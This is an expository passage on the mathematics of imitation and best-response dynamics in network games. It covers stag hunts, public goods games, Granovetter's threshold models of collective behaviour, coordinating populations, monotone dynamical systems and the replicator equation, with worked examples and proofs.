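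Riehl, Ramazi and Cao (2017), in *Control of Asynchronous Imitation Dynamics on Networks*, prove that imitate-the-best is monotone when all agents are opponent-coordinating and have two actions. Suppose an imitator chooses B because the highest earner it sees uses B, and then other agents move from A to B. Agents who already used B have at least as many neighbours on B as before, so their payoffs can't fall, while those who still use A have no more neighbours on A than before, so their payoffs can't rise. The highest payoff among B users is therefore still at least as high as the highest among A users, and the imitator still chooses B. The agents may have different payoff tables, as long as every agent is opponent-coordinating.

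Sakhaei and colleagues point out that a condition on an imitator's own payoff table is not enough. On the line, i hunts stag both before and after l's switch, so its hare payoffs have no effect. Giving i opponent-coordinating payoffs would change nothing unless k had them too.

### Why these networks settle

Riehl and colleagues report that they had also proved convergence for networks of opponent-coordinating imitators. According to Sakhaei and colleagues, such networks settle under any activation order in which every agent keeps getting turns. The ring of three firms had monotone rules and still cycled, so monotonicity alone can't guarantee convergence.

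These imitators cannot cycle if each diagonal entry is strictly larger than the others in its row. The proof lists the payoffs of all agents from highest to lowest. Suppose i switches from A to B because its neighbour j uses B and earns more than any A user that i can see. After the switch, j earns more, because one more of its neighbours matches it. The only agents who can lose are i and its neighbours on A, and all of them earned less than j. Therefore, if we compare the old and new lists from the top, the first entry that differs is higher in the new list. Since every switch improves the list in this sense, the list is a potential function for imitators, and the switching must stop.

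In the stag hunt, the list of payoffs can get worse. When i copies k after l has switched, the payoffs go from 12, 8, 8, 0 to 7, 7, 0, 0. The argument also requires links to run both ways, so that j gains when i copies it. In the ring of three firms, the links ran only one way.

Monotonicity also makes the effect of rewards predictable. Suppose a network of opponent-coordinating imitators is at rest, and certain agents start receiving a reward for using B. Riehl and colleagues prove that no agent then switches from B to A, and that the network reaches the same new rest point in every activation order. Because the set of B users only grows, an agent that switches to B in one order eventually does so in any other, and n agents make at most n switches in total.

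This makes a reward easy to test, since simulating one order is enough. Riehl and colleagues use this to search for the cheapest payments that bring everyone to B. Their method repeatedly pays the agent that brings the most new neighbours on B per unit of money. In simulated networks of 20 agents, this method cost about 2% more on average than the best solution from an exhaustive search, while paying randomly chosen agents cost over a third more. No payment works if everyone starts at A, because imitators then have nobody on B to copy.

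### Networks that never settle

*Evolutionary Matrix-Game Dynamics Under Imitation in Heterogeneous Populations* notes that theory guarantees convergence for fewer networks of imitators than of best responders, and that researchers more often observe lasting oscillations among imitators. *The lower convergence tendency of imitators compared to best responders* (Cao, Riehl and Ramazi, 2022) is about this difference.

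In an example network of six hunters, hunter i has two neighbours, j and k, and k has three other neighbours who deal only with k and hunt hare. Everyone has the stag hunt payoffs except j, who can catch a stag alone. Whatever i does, j earns 8 from hunting stag and 1 from hunting hare. The gain from stag is always 7 for j, so increasing differences hold for all six. At the start, j hunts stag and k hunts hare.

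| i hunts | j earns | i earns | k earns | i's next choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hare | 8 | 7 | 4 | Stag, copying j |
| Stag | 8 | 8 | 9 | Hare, copying k |

Only i ever switches. When i hunts hare, j earns more than i, so i switches to stag the next time it revises. When i hunts stag, k earns more than i, so i switches back to hare. This happens in every activation order. Player k never switches, because all of its neighbours hunt hare when i does, and k earns more than i when i hunts stag. A best responder in i's place would keep hunting stag, which earns 8 instead of 7. The imitator switches to hare partly because k earns 3 from neighbours that i doesn't have.

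The example needs two different payoff tables. If j also had the stag hunt payoffs, i's move to stag would raise j's payoff by 8 and k's by only 5, so stag would look better after the move than before. When all agents share one table with increasing differences, an imitator never reverses its move until another agent has moved.

This protection depends on imitators copying the highest earner. Suppose instead that a revising hunter looks at one random neighbour and, if that neighbour earned more, copies it with a probability proportional to the difference. Ten hunters with the stag hunt payoffs stand in a ring, and nine of them hunt stag. The hare hunter earns 12 and each of its neighbours earns 8, so a neighbour eventually copies it. The two adjacent hare hunters now earn 7 each, while the stag hunters next to them earn 8. No stag hunter copies them, and eventually one of the two switches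 back to stag. The remaining hare hunter earns 12 again, so with one revision at a time, the ring alternates between one and two hare hunters forever.

If all hunters revise together, the ring can escape, because both hare hunters may switch to stag in the same round. In *On the Imitation Strategy for Games on Graphs*, Cooper, Dyer and Mohanaraj (2011) study this simultaneous version, assuming that each agent independently starts with stag with some fixed probability. For payoffs like these, they prove that, with a probability that approaches 1 as the ring grows, everyone ends up hunting stag within a number of rounds at most proportional to the number of agents. Networks of copiers can therefore settle without opponent-coordinating payoffs. This reverses the pattern in the technology games, where simultaneous revision created cycles that single revisions avoided.

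### Three actions and shared projects

When there are only two actions, an agent that switches from A to B strengthens B and weakens A, but with three actions a switch can strengthen one that the imitator wasn't considering before. Suppose agents choose 0, 1 or 2, and earn 5 from each neighbour who makes the same choice, 3 from each whose choice differs by 1, and 0 from each whose choice differs by 2. These payoffs are opponent-coordinating and have increasing differences.

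An imitator at 2 has two neighbours:

- The neighbour at 2 has one other neighbour, also at 2, and earns 5 + 5 = 10.
- The neighbour at 1 has two other neighbours, both at 0, and earns 3 + 3 + 3 = 9.

The imitator earns 8, so it stays at 2. If one of the agents at 0 moves up to 1, the neighbour at 1 earns 11, and the imitator moves down to 1. Again, one agent has raised its action and caused another to lower its own. Best responders with these payoffs remain monotone.

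Sakhaei and colleagues give a similar example in which an imitator abandons an action although nobody else has left it. The proof that rewards lead to a single rest point fails in such cases, but convergence still holds because the payoff-list argument doesn't require monotonicity. The agent that i copies still gains from i's switch, and the agents who may lose, whatever action they use, earned no more than the agent i copied.

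Payoffs that depend on whole groups cause a different problem. In the public goods game that Sakhaei and colleagues describe, each agent hosts a project with its neighbours and takes part in theirs. An agent contributes either to every project it takes part in or to none. The money in each project grows by a fixed factor, and all participants share it equally, whether or not they contributed.

On the earlier line j–i–k–l, with contributions of 3 and a factor of 4, each contribution becomes 12. The projects hosted by j and l have two participants each, and those hosted by i and k have three. If i contributes, it pays 9 and gets back 6 + 4 + 4 = 14, a gain of 5. k also gains 5 by contributing, and j and l each gain 4. These gains do not depend on what the other agents do, so the game has increasing differences, and best responders all contribute once each has had one turn.

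| Contributors | j | i | k | l |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| j and i | 14 | 15 | 12 | 4 |
| j, i and l | 14 | 19 | 22 | 8 |

If i is an imitator, it contributes in the first case. Once l also contributes, k earns 22 without contributing, so i copies k and stops contributing. That leaves j and l earning 4 next to non-contributors who earn 14, so they stop too. Nobody then contributes, although contributing is the best choice for all four. The opponent-coordinating condition compares payoffs within pairs, but here a non-contributor benefits from every contributor in its projects. Sakhaei and colleagues cite examples of public goods networks in which imitators never settle.

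### Copying only when it pays

A rational imitator copies the highest earner it sees only if doing so would raise its own payoff, given what its neighbours are doing. On the stag hunt line, i would stay with stag even after seeing k earn 12, because i would earn only 7 from hare. In the network of six, i would also stay with stag, and the switching would stop.

In the public goods game, each rational imitator has one action that is always better for it, so it switches at most once. Sakhaei and colleagues note that networks of rational imitators settle in this game even though their rule need not be monotone.

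Rational imitators with two actions also settle in the stag hunt, in any order of single revisions. As in the technology games, increasing differences give each agent a threshold for the number of neighbours hunting stag. We can score a state by counting the links between stag hunters and subtracting the stag hunters' thresholds. When an agent with n stag-hunting neighbours and threshold θ revises, the score changes by n − θ if it moves to stag and by θ − n if it moves to hare, and the change is positive in both cases. The agents can have different thresholds, so the score also works for best responders with different payoff tables.

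Like other imitators, rational imitators can't take up an action that none of their neighbours uses. If nobody contributes in the public goods game, nobody starts, although each would gain by contributing. *Relative best response dynamics in finite and convex network game* studies a related rule, under which players choose the best action among those their neighbours use. Play under this rule can also stop at states that are not Nash equilibria.

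### Copiers among best responders

Real groups may contain both kinds of agent. *From Discrete to Continuous Mixed Populations of Conformists, Nonconformists, and Imitators* (2026) finds very few studies that combine them and allow almost arbitrary payoffs. More is known about coordination payoffs, where each diagonal entry of the payoff matrix is at least as large as every other entry in its row and column. The technology payoffs meet this condition, but the stag hunt payoffs violate it in the hare row.

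Sakhaei and colleagues prove that a network with two actions and coordination payoffs settles with probability 1 under random activation, for any mix of best responders, imitators and rational imitators. All three rules are monotone with these payoffs, so the up-then-down argument from the technology games applies. The condition on rows is enough for monotonicity. It implies increasing differences, so it covers the best responders too.

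It is harder to say whether networks that mix imitators and best responders settle whatever order the agents update in. *Equilibration of Coordinating Imitation and Best-Response Dynamics* (2023) starts from earlier work that used potential functions to answer this question for networks made up entirely of one type or the other. The two functions don't combine, because a move by one type of agent can reverse the progress measured by the other type's function. A best responder may leave A because most of its neighbours use B, even if this reduces the payoff of its most successful neighbour, who uses A. That can worsen the payoff list used for imitators. An imitator may copy one very successful neighbour when most of its other neighbours do the opposite, which can lower the score that best responders always raise.

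On a line, the problem becomes manageable. Hasheminejad, in *Convergence Analysis of Heterogeneous Decision-making Populations*, divides the line into sections, which are unbroken runs of agents with the same action, and proves convergence in any order of single revisions. For imitators who include themselves in the comparison, and coordination payoffs in which the diagonal entries are strictly larger, a short proof is possible:

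1. An agent whose neighbours all share its action never switches. An imitator there has nothing else to copy, and a best responder wants to match. No section can therefore split, and the number of sections never rises.
2. Once this number has stopped falling, only an agent with one neighbour on each side of a border can switch, since any other switch would remove a section. A best responder in that position always faces one neighbour on A and one on B, so it always prefers the same action and switches at most once more.
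3. After the last switch by a best responder, only imitators move. Each of their switches improves the payoff list, so they stop too.

The same proof works for a ring but not for every network, because a best responder with more neighbours can face different mixes of A and B and may change its preference many times. Hasheminejad extends the result to starlike networks, in which several lines meet at one agent, and to a class called sparse trees. He describes other network structures as an open challenge.

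Not all of those other structures converge in every order, because a mixed network of 26 agents can cycle. Every agent earns 1 for each neighbour that uses its standard. The network has a left and a right half, and each half contains one imitator, two best-responding followers and two hubs, one using standard A and the other B. Each hub also has four neighbours that are linked only to it and use its standard. The hubs and these neighbours are best responders too. Each follower is linked to the imitator and both hubs in its half, and each imitator is also linked to both hubs in the other half.

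A hub never switches, because four of its seven neighbours always match it. A follower is linked to one hub on A and one on B, so its best response is to match its imitator. An imitator earns at most 3 and its followers at most 2, while every hub earns at least 4, so the imitator copies the more successful of the two hubs it sees. If both followers in the other half use B, the B hub there earns at least 6 and the A hub at most 5. Each imitator therefore adopts the standard of the other half's followers when those two followers agree.

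| Who has just revised | Left imitator | Left followers | Right imitator | Right followers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | B | B | A | A |
| Right imitator | B | B | B | A |
| Left imitator | A | B | B | A |
| All four followers, one by one | A | A | B | B |

After one round, the two halves have exchanged standards, and a second round in the same order returns them to where they started. The hubs and their own neighbours can take their turns at any point without changing anything. The network therefore never settles, even though everyone keeps getting turns and all payoffs reward matching. This also means that no potential function can cover all mixed networks with coordination payoffs.

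The cycle depends on the order of revision. If the right followers revise before the left imitator in the first round, they move to B, the left imitator stays at B, and the network is at rest. Under random activation, the theorem of Sakhaei and colleagues guarantees that the network eventually leaves the cycle and settles.

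## Rules with no payoff behind them: thresholds and copying the nearest neighbour

The proof of the theorem that gets the network of 26 agents out of its cycle uses payoffs only to show that best responders and imitators follow monotone rules. The rest of the proof uses only the rules. Someone who leaves a boring lecture once ten others have left also follows a monotone rule, as does someone who buys whatever phone their nearest colleague has, though we may not know what either gains by it.

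Most of the theory of supermodular games applies when such agents have two ordered actions. Sakhaei and colleagues, who prove that groups of these agents settle under random activation, conclude instead that "none of the established theories regarding supermodular games are applicable", because the agents may have no utility functions, meaning no payoffs they try to maximise.

### A crowd with a hundred thresholds

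In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), Granovetter imagines 100 people in a square where a riot may start. A person's threshold is the number of others who must be rioting before that person joins. One person has threshold 0, one has threshold 1, and so on up to 99. The first breaks a window, the second joins, then the third, until all 100 are rioting. If the person with threshold 1 had threshold 2 instead, the first person would still break a window, but nobody else would join.

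Let r be the share of the crowd that is rioting and F(r) the share whose threshold is at most r. The share rioting in the next round is F(r), so the rest points are the solutions of F(r) = r. The first crowd has one rest point, with 100 rioters. The second has two, with 1 and 100. Granovetter starts with nobody rioting, and because F(r) never falls as r rises, each crowd reaches its lowest rest point. If one more person in the second crowd joined the lone rioter by accident, both people with threshold 2 would follow, and soon everyone would.

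Outcomes can be this sensitive in less artificial crowds too. When thresholds follow a normal distribution with mean 25, at most about six people riot if the standard deviation is below roughly 12.2. Just above that value, nearly everyone riots. Granovetter also considers a large city where each threshold from 0% to 99% is equally common and crowds of 100 form at random. About 37% of crowds contain nobody with threshold 0, and another 14% contain one such person but nobody with threshold 1. So more than half of all crowds produce at most one rioter.

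Granovetter's rioters do have utilities. He assumes that they are rational and that each one's threshold is the riot size at which joining becomes better than staying out. Joining becomes more attractive as the riot grows because the risk of arrest falls. But he calculates the riot's final size from the thresholds alone. He preferred this approach to game theory, which he thought had trouble with people who differ from each other and who respond to earlier decisions. Supermodular games, which Topkis introduced a year after his paper, allow players to differ in any way that preserves increasing differences, and adaptive dynamics let them respond to what others have already done.

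People may also pay more attention to their friends. Suppose 48 of 100 people are rioting and someone with a threshold of 50% counts each friend twice. If 15 of this person's 20 friends are rioting, the perceived share is 63/120, or 52.5%, and the person joins. The linear threshold model, described in the survey *Opinion Dynamics* (2025), generalises this by giving each neighbour a weight. Such rules are monotone as long as no weight is negative. *On Threshold Models over Finite Networks* (2012) notes that most studies of the model don't let agents leave once they have joined. It lets them leave, and shows that the resulting dynamics are identical to best response in a coordination game on the network.

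### Coordinating populations

Sakhaei and colleagues define their agents without payoffs. Let fᵢ(x) be the option that agent i would choose in state x. For two states y and z, let K(z, y) be the set of options that at least one agent uses in z but did not use in y. Agent i is coordinating if, for every y and z, fᵢ(z) is either fᵢ(y) or a member of K(z, y). A coordinating population consists entirely of such agents.

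In one example, agents are points on a plane, no two pairs are the same distance apart, and each agent copies its nearest neighbour. In a simulation with 200 agents and four options, the number using each option changed only from 36, 44, 59 and 61 to 38, 47, 50 and 65 before everyone stopped switching.

If agents revise one at a time and all keep getting turns, this population settles whatever the order. Suppose an arrow runs from each agent to its nearest neighbour. Along any path of arrows, each one is shorter than the last unless it leads straight back, so every path ends at two agents who are each other's nearest neighbour. The first time either of them revises, the two agree, and neither changes again. After that, agents who copy one of the two change at most once more. Once they have settled, the same is true of the agents who copy them, and so on outwards. The ring of three firms can't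 arise here, because the distances would have to keep shrinking all the way round. But if everyone revises at the same time, two mutual nearest neighbours who start with different options swap them forever.

Other coordinating populations can cycle even under single revisions, as the ring does. The proof that they settle under random activation uses the fixed list of agents from the technology games, which Sakhaei and colleagues build in stages:

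1. Agent 1 revises once and is then content with its choice.
2. Suppose agents 1 to q are content. Agent q + 1 revises once. If it keeps its option, all q + 1 agents are content and the stage is over.
3. If it switches to an option B, then B is the only option that anyone has newly taken up. The first q agents can therefore switch only to B, and agent q + 1 has no reason to leave it.
4. The first q agents now revise in the order q, q − 1, …, 1, and repeat this q times. Each pass either moves at least one more agent to B or finds them all content. At most q agents can move, so q passes are enough.

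The theorem assumes that activations are independent and that each agent's chance of being activated next never falls below some positive number, so the list eventually appears with probability 1. For three equally likely agents, the list has eight entries and appears in a given block of eight draws with probability 1/6,561.

*Fixing monotone Boolean networks asynchronously* (Aracena, Gadouleau and colleagues, 2018) had already given a similar, slightly shorter list for agents with two actions. A Boolean network is a set of update rules for such agents, and biologists use these networks to model genes that switch on and off. The list for three agents is 1, 2, 1, 3, 1, 2, 1. For ten agents it has at most 245 entries, compared with 295 in the list by Sakhaei and colleagues. Both lengths grow with the cube of the number of agents.

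A list that works for every monotone group of n agents needs at least about n² entries. To see why, suppose one agent always adopts and the others follow in a chain, each copying the one before. If nobody has adopted at the start, the list must contain the agents in the order of the chain, possibly with others in between. The chain could have any order, so the list must contain every ordering of the agents in this way, and the shortest such list has about n² entries.

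Aracena and colleagues show that a fixed list for a single group can also need a number of entries proportional to n². In their construction, some agents never change their actions, and those actions determine which chain the other agents form. A fixed list has to work for every pattern of those actions. The up-then-down procedure avoids this because it depends on the current state. Some rules need only a shorter fixed list. If there are at least three agents and each adopts exactly when everyone it watches has adopted, a list designed for the particular network needs at most 2n − 2 entries.

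### Satisfaction as a payoff

Suppose each agent has two actions, 0 and 1. Sakhaei and colleagues define agent i's satisfaction sᵢ(x) as 1 if xᵢ = fᵢ(x), meaning that the agent's rule prescribes its current action, and 0 otherwise. They observe that coordinating agents' satisfaction has increasing differences, but they don't apply the theory of supermodular games because satisfaction is not the agents' utility. But the theorems don't require a payoff to be something anyone wants. The following derivation, which is not in their paper, uses satisfaction as the payoff of a game.

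An agent at action 1 is satisfied when its rule returns 1, so sᵢ(1, ·) = fᵢ(1, ·), where the dot stands for the others' actions. An agent at action 0 is satisfied when its rule returns 0, so sᵢ(0, ·) = 1 − fᵢ(0, ·). The gain from the higher action is therefore

sᵢ(1, ·) − sᵢ(0, ·) = fᵢ(1, ·) + fᵢ(0, ·) − 1.

If the rule is monotone, neither term on the right that involves fᵢ can fall when others move up, so the game has increasing differences. Each agent chooses from finitely many numbers, so the game also meets the other conditions for a supermodular game. The table shows the gain for two agents who join once two others have joined. One leaves if the number drops, and the other never leaves.

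| Agent | Others who have joined | fᵢ(0, ·) | fᵢ(1, ·) | Gain from joining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can leave | Fewer than 2 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Can leave | 2 or more | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Never leaves | Fewer than 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Never leaves | 2 or more | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The Nash equilibria of this game are exactly the rest points of the rules. At a rest point everyone has the highest possible payoff of 1, so nobody can gain by switching. Conversely, suppose an agent is dissatisfied at a Nash equilibrium. Switching must then leave it dissatisfied too, so its rule returns 1 when it plays 0 and 0 when it plays 1. A monotone rule can't do this, because raising the agent's own action never lowers the action the rule returns.

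The rule also coincides with best response in the satisfaction game if agents keep their current action in a tie, so several theorems from the price game carry over. There is a lowest and a highest rest point, which the group reaches by repeatedly applying the rules from the lowest and highest states, respectively. By Milgrom and Roberts's Theorem 8, any group that keeps revising eventually stays between these points, even if agents respond to outdated counts, as long as they eventually disregard old ones. If there is only one rest point, the group reaches it regardless of the order in which agents revise, even if they all revise at once.

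Their Theorem 6 on changes in a parameter also applies. A change that makes some agents' rules return 1 in more states can't lower the lowest or the highest rest point. Raising one person's threshold from 1 to 2 in Granovetter's crowd has the opposite effect on that person's rule, so neither rest point can rise. The highest stays at 100 and the lowest falls from 100 to 1. The theorem gives the direction of such changes but not their size.

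The result by Riehl and colleagues on rewarding imitators also extends to agents without payoffs. Sakhaei and colleagues prove that when any coordinating population starts at rest and one option is then rewarded, agents switch only to that option. The population also reaches the same new rest point whatever order the agents act in, as long as they all keep getting turns.

Tarski's theorem guarantees a rest point even without payoffs. The satisfaction game is useful because it also lets us apply the results on elimination and learning.

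Any rule that ignores the agent's own current action is a best response in its satisfaction game, even the rule of doing the opposite of everyone else. We therefore can't predict how the group behaves just because we can invent a payoff that fits the rule. The predictions depend on increasing differences, which depend on whether the rule is monotone in an order we had before inventing the payoff.

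With more than two ordered actions, satisfaction no longer works as the payoff. If others move up and the rule's choice rises from 1 to 2, the agent's gain from moving from 0 to 1 falls from 1 to 0. For rules that ignore the agent's own action, we can instead use the payoff −(xᵢ − fᵢ)², much as Etessami and colleagues did to turn monotone maps into games. The gain from raising an action from x′ to x is then (x − x′)(2fᵢ − x − x′), which rises with fᵢ.

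### Two actions and one missing counterexample

Sakhaei and colleagues also argue that an agent with a supermodular payoff need not be coordinating, but their counterexample doesn't support the claim. It uses an agent with payoff 1 − xᵢ, where xᵢ is 0 or 1. They say this agent prefers 1 in one state and 0 in another. However, its payoff is 1 from action 0 and 0 from action 1 whatever the others do, so its best response is always 0. A constant rule is coordinating, so this agent is coordinating.

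If there are two actions and agents keep their current action in a tie, the coordinating rules are exactly the best responses of games with increasing differences. Increasing differences make best responses monotone, and a monotone rule with two actions is coordinating. Conversely, the satisfaction game turns every coordinating rule into a best response. Sakhaei and colleagues had left open when the two properties are equivalent. This result doesn't cover imitators, such as those in the stag hunt on a line, because they don't best-respond to their own payoffs.

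The coordinating property implies increasing differences in satisfaction, but the converse is false, although the paper also describes the two as equivalent. For example, an agent that switches every time it revises is never satisfied, so its gain in satisfaction from action 1 is always 0. This trivially meets the condition for increasing differences, but the agent's rule is not monotone and has no rest point.

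### What satisfaction does not measure

Milgrom and Roberts's Theorem 7 ranks equilibria by what players earn in them. In the satisfaction game, everyone earns 1 at every rest point, so the theorem can't distinguish between them. If Ada and Ben follow best response in the search game, their original payoffs are 0 when both stay home and 2 when both search, but they are equally satisfied in both cases. We can't say which rest point is better for them without knowing what they want.

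Eliminating dominated actions also means something different when agents follow rules instead of maximizing payoffs. In the price game, a firm that knows its rival's profit function can work out that the rival will not charge a dominated price. In the satisfaction game, an action is dominated if the agent's rule rejects it whichever of their remaining actions the others take. Staying out of the riot is dominated for the person with threshold 0, even though joining may well leave that person worse off. Elimination still predicts what agents will do, but it no longer describes how they would choose if they reasoned about their interests.

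The same goes for mixed equilibria, in which agents randomise. They depend on the sizes of the payoffs, and the values 0 and 1 are arbitrary. Other numbers could produce the same update rules but different mixed equilibria.

### Monotone systems outside game theory

Mathematicians study monotone rules without payoffs as monotone dynamical systems. *Monotone maps* (Hirsch and Smith, 2005) reviews the case in which all parts of the system update together in discrete steps. If such a system ever reaches a state higher than an earlier one, it never reaches a state lower than an earlier one. A cycle therefore can't contain two states with one above the other. The two firms that swap standards fit this result, since neither (A, B) nor (B, A) is above the other.

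A cycle can even attract play that starts elsewhere. In one of their examples, two agents choose any real number, and each responds to the other's number x with 2 arctan x, which rises with x. If they start at (−2, 2) and revise together, they move to about (2.21, −2.21), then to (−2.29, 2.29), and approach a cycle in which they swap −2.33 and 2.33 forever. Nearby starting points lead to the same cycle. If they take turns instead, the first moves to 2.21 and the second to 2.29, and both approach 2.33.

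In continuous time, agents adjust gradually and can't jump past each other like this. Hirsch and Smith (2006), in *Monotone Dynamical Systems*, give the example of cooperating species, where a larger population of one never slows the growth of another. If each species affects all the others, directly or through other species, and the populations stay bounded, almost every starting point leads to an equilibrium under mild conditions, and no cycle attracts nearby states.

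According to *Sharpened dynamics alternative and its C¹-robustness for strongly monotone discrete dynamical systems* (2021), there is no equally general result for systems that change in discrete steps. With smooth rules, typical starting points lead to a single rest point or a longer cycle. Threshold rules are not smooth, because they jump from 0 to 1. They still settle with probability 1 when agents revise one at a time at random, and the argument for this does not require smoothness.

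The continuous theory is also useful for games with payoffs. In *Stochastic Approximation, Cooperative Dynamics and Supermodular Games*, Benaïm and Faure (2010) extend earlier results on stochastic fictitious play, in which players respond to how often actions were played in the past, with small random shocks to their choices. The average movement of play follows a cooperative system of the kind Hirsch studied, and Benaïm and Faure use this to prove convergence in supermodular games.

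### Agents who avoid the majority

Hirsch and Smith also describe when reversing the order of some agents' actions makes a system monotone. Suppose each agent's influence on another always has the same sign, and no two agents influence each other with opposite signs. Such a reversal then exists exactly when every closed loop of influence contains an even number of negative links. The reversal worked for two firms that choose quantities because their loop has two negative links, but it failed for three because they form a loop with three.

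Sakhaei and colleagues give a simple example where monotonicity can't be used to guarantee a rest point. Three agents choose Red or Blue, and each picks the colour that fewer of the three currently use, counting itself. If two are Red and one is Blue, both Red agents want to be Blue. If one of them switches, two are Blue and both want to be Red. If all three have the same colour, they all want the other one. At least one agent wants to switch in every state, so there is no rest point, and the group never settles, whatever order the agents move in, as long as each keeps getting turns.

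The satisfaction game doesn't help here either. With two Red agents and one Blue, each Red agent has one Red and one Blue neighbour, so it is in the majority and dissatisfied whichever colour it picks. It gains nothing by switching, and the Blue agent is already satisfied, so the state is a Nash equilibrium of the satisfaction game but not a rest point. Reversing colours can't fix this, because an agent's own colour counts against itself, and that alone is a loop with one negative link.

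The example depends on agents counting themselves. If each looks only at the other two and keeps its colour in a tie, the state with two Red agents and one Blue is a rest point. *Networked Anti-Coordination Games Meet Graphical Dynamical Systems* (2023) studies networks of agents that count themselves and networks of agents that don't, using inverted thresholds, where an agent takes action 1 only if enough agents chose action 0. Sakhaei and colleagues note that best responders who prefer to differ from their neighbours do settle. When one agent revises at a time, the mutual influence in the technology games explains why they settle. Sakhaei and colleagues leave open whether a general property, opposite to theirs, covers such agents.

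Groups with no monotone structure often settle too. Aracena and colleagues cite a theorem by Bollobás, Gotsman and Shamir on large groups whose two-action rules are drawn at random from all possible rules. With probability close to 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, such a group has a route from every state to a rest point, so it settles under random activation. Monotonicity guarantees these routes and keeps them short. Without monotonicity, a group of n agents may have to pass through all 2ⁿ states one revision at a time, which for ten agents takes 1,023 revisions in the right order.

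These difficulties arise only when influence runs in loops. If no chain of influence leads back to its starting point, the group has a single rest point whatever rules the agents follow. The group reaches that point if each agent revises once, after everyone who influences it has revised.

### Three or more options

The definition of a coordinating agent doesn't require the options to have an order, so it appears to cover choices such as which of four brands of phone to buy. Sakhaei and colleagues give an example in which each agent adopts the most common option among the agents within a distance of 50. In a simulation, all 200 agents ended up with the same option. They describe this population as coordinating, but it doesn't meet their definition.

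| State | Option 1 | Option 2 | Option 3 | Most common |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| y | 5 | 0 | 4 | Option 1 |
| z | 3 | 2 | 4 | Option 3 |

Between y and z, two agents moved from option 1 to option 2. No other option gained agents, so a coordinating agent could choose only option 1 or option 2 in z. An agent that follows the most common option instead chooses option 3, although nobody has moved to it.

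The population can still settle, for a reason that doesn't depend on the proof with the fixed list. Suppose agents revise one at a time and keep their current option when there is a tie. Because being within a distance of 50 is mutual, each switch then increases the number of neighbouring pairs that agree. This number is a potential function, so the switching must eventually stop.

Few rules with three or more options satisfy the definition. Since it applies to every pair of states, we can exchange y and z. It then requires an agent that chooses option A to keep choosing it as long as everyone at A stays there, whatever the rest do. The definition is therefore equivalent to the condition that Sakhaei and colleagues call restrictive coordinating, which they consider a stronger, special case.

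Whether an agent chooses A therefore depends only on who else is at A. A set of agents is decisive for A if the agent chooses A whenever all of them do. If the empty set is decisive for some option, the agent always chooses that option. Otherwise, whenever one group is at A and everyone else is at B, exactly one of the two groups is decisive for its option. This also holds if everyone else is at C instead, so a group that is decisive for B is also decisive for C, and the decisive sets are the same for every option.

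The set of all agents is decisive. If we divide a decisive set into two parts and put one at A, the other at B and everyone outside the set at C, exactly one of the two parts is decisive, because the outsiders can't be. Repeating the division leaves a single decisive agent, and the rule is to copy that agent. With three or more options, a coordinating agent must therefore either always choose the same option or always copy one particular agent, which may be itself. Copying the nearest neighbour meets this condition, but following a majority, a plurality or the most successful neighbour generally doesn't.

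The rules that pass are constant rules and rules that copy one agent. Both are monotone under any ranking of the options, so Tarski's theorem covers them too. For unordered options, the general theorem on coordinating populations adds little beyond these two cases.

### Preferences without a utility function

Some agents have preferences that no utility function can represent. Suppose someone prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. A utility function would have to assign A a higher number than B, B a higher number than C, and C a higher number than A, which is impossible. Shafer and Sonnenschein (1975), in *Equilibrium in abstract economies without ordered preferences*, proved that equilibria exist even when players have such preferences or can't compare some of the options. An equilibrium here is a state in which no player has a feasible action they prefer to their current one.

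The proof uses convexity and continuity instead of order. Players must be able to choose any action between two feasible ones, and their preferences must not change abruptly. A player's current action must also never be a mixture of actions that the player prefers to it. The person with circular preferences meets these conditions if they can choose lotteries over A, B and C, and prefer one lottery to another when they are more likely to prefer the first one's result to the second's than the reverse. They then like no other lottery better than the one that gives each option an equal chance. *Existence of Maximal Elements and Equilibria in Linear Topological Spaces* proves a related theorem that allows infinitely many goods and a countably infinite number of agents.

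Tarski's theorem covers Granovetter's crowd, but this theorem doesn't, because people in the crowd must either join or stay out, with no actions in between. This theorem does, however, cover agents who want to differ from each other. Suppose each of the three agents in the minority example can choose any shade from 0 for Red to 1 for Blue, and wants its shade to be as close as possible to 1 minus the group's average. All three are then content at 1/2, a choice the original example did not allow.

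## Large populations: when copying behaves like best response

Imitators often depart from best response because the agents they compare are in different positions. When two firms compete, each faces the other's price, and on the line of four hunters, k had a neighbour that i didn't. These differences nearly vanish in a large, well-mixed population, where everyone interacts equally with everyone else. If all agents also share one payoff table, everyone who takes an action earns the same, so comparing agents amounts to comparing actions.

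Suppose a share x of such a population hunts stag, with the same payoffs as on the line. A stag hunter earns 8x per encounter on average, and a hare hunter earns 6x + (1 − x) = 5x + 1. The two are equal at x = 1/3. Above that share, stag is the best response and stag hunters earn more than hare hunters, so best responders and imitators both hunt stag. Below that share, hare is the best response and hare hunters earn more, so both hunt hare.

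In small groups, imitation and best response still differ because nobody meets themselves. Among ten hunters, five of whom hunt stag, each stag hunter meets four others and earns 32 in total. Each hare hunter meets five stag hunters and four hare hunters and earns 34, so imitators choose hare. But a hare hunter who switched to stag would earn 40, so a best responder switches. Stag hunters earn more than hare hunters only when there are at least six of them, while a best responder who hunts hare switches when at least four others hunt stag. Among 1,000 hunters, these thresholds are 336 and 334.

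Population size has a similar effect in the price game, where two imitators settle at 3 instead of the equilibrium price of 4. Suppose thousands of firms compete in random pairs and all charge 3. A firm that tries 3.75 earns less than its rival but more than nearly all the other firms, so other firms copy the higher price.

If all firms sell in one market, the equilibrium output of best responders approaches the output of imitators as the number of firms grows. In the quantity game with n firms, each best responder produces 90/(n + 1) in equilibrium and each imitator produces 90/n. With two firms these outputs are 30 and 45, but with a hundred they are 0.891 and 0.9.

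### The replicator equation

Suppose that agents occasionally look at one other agent at random and, if it earns more, copy it with a probability proportional to the difference. Let xᵢ be the share of the population using action i, Fᵢ what they earn, and F̄ the average payoff. Users of j meet users of i at a rate proportional to xⱼxᵢ, so the net flow from j to i is xⱼxᵢ(Fᵢ − Fⱼ). If i earns less than j, this expression is negative and the flow runs the other way. Adding up the flows from all other actions gives

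dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ Σⱼ xⱼ(Fᵢ − Fⱼ) = xᵢ(Fᵢ − F̄).

This is the replicator equation, which biologists introduced in 1978 as a model of natural selection. Mertikopoulos and Viossat (2022), in *Survival of dominated strategies under imitation dynamics*, list two other copying rules that lead to it. In one, an agent is more likely to copy someone with a high payoff, whatever its own payoff is. In the other, an agent is more likely to copy whomever it meets when its own payoff is low.

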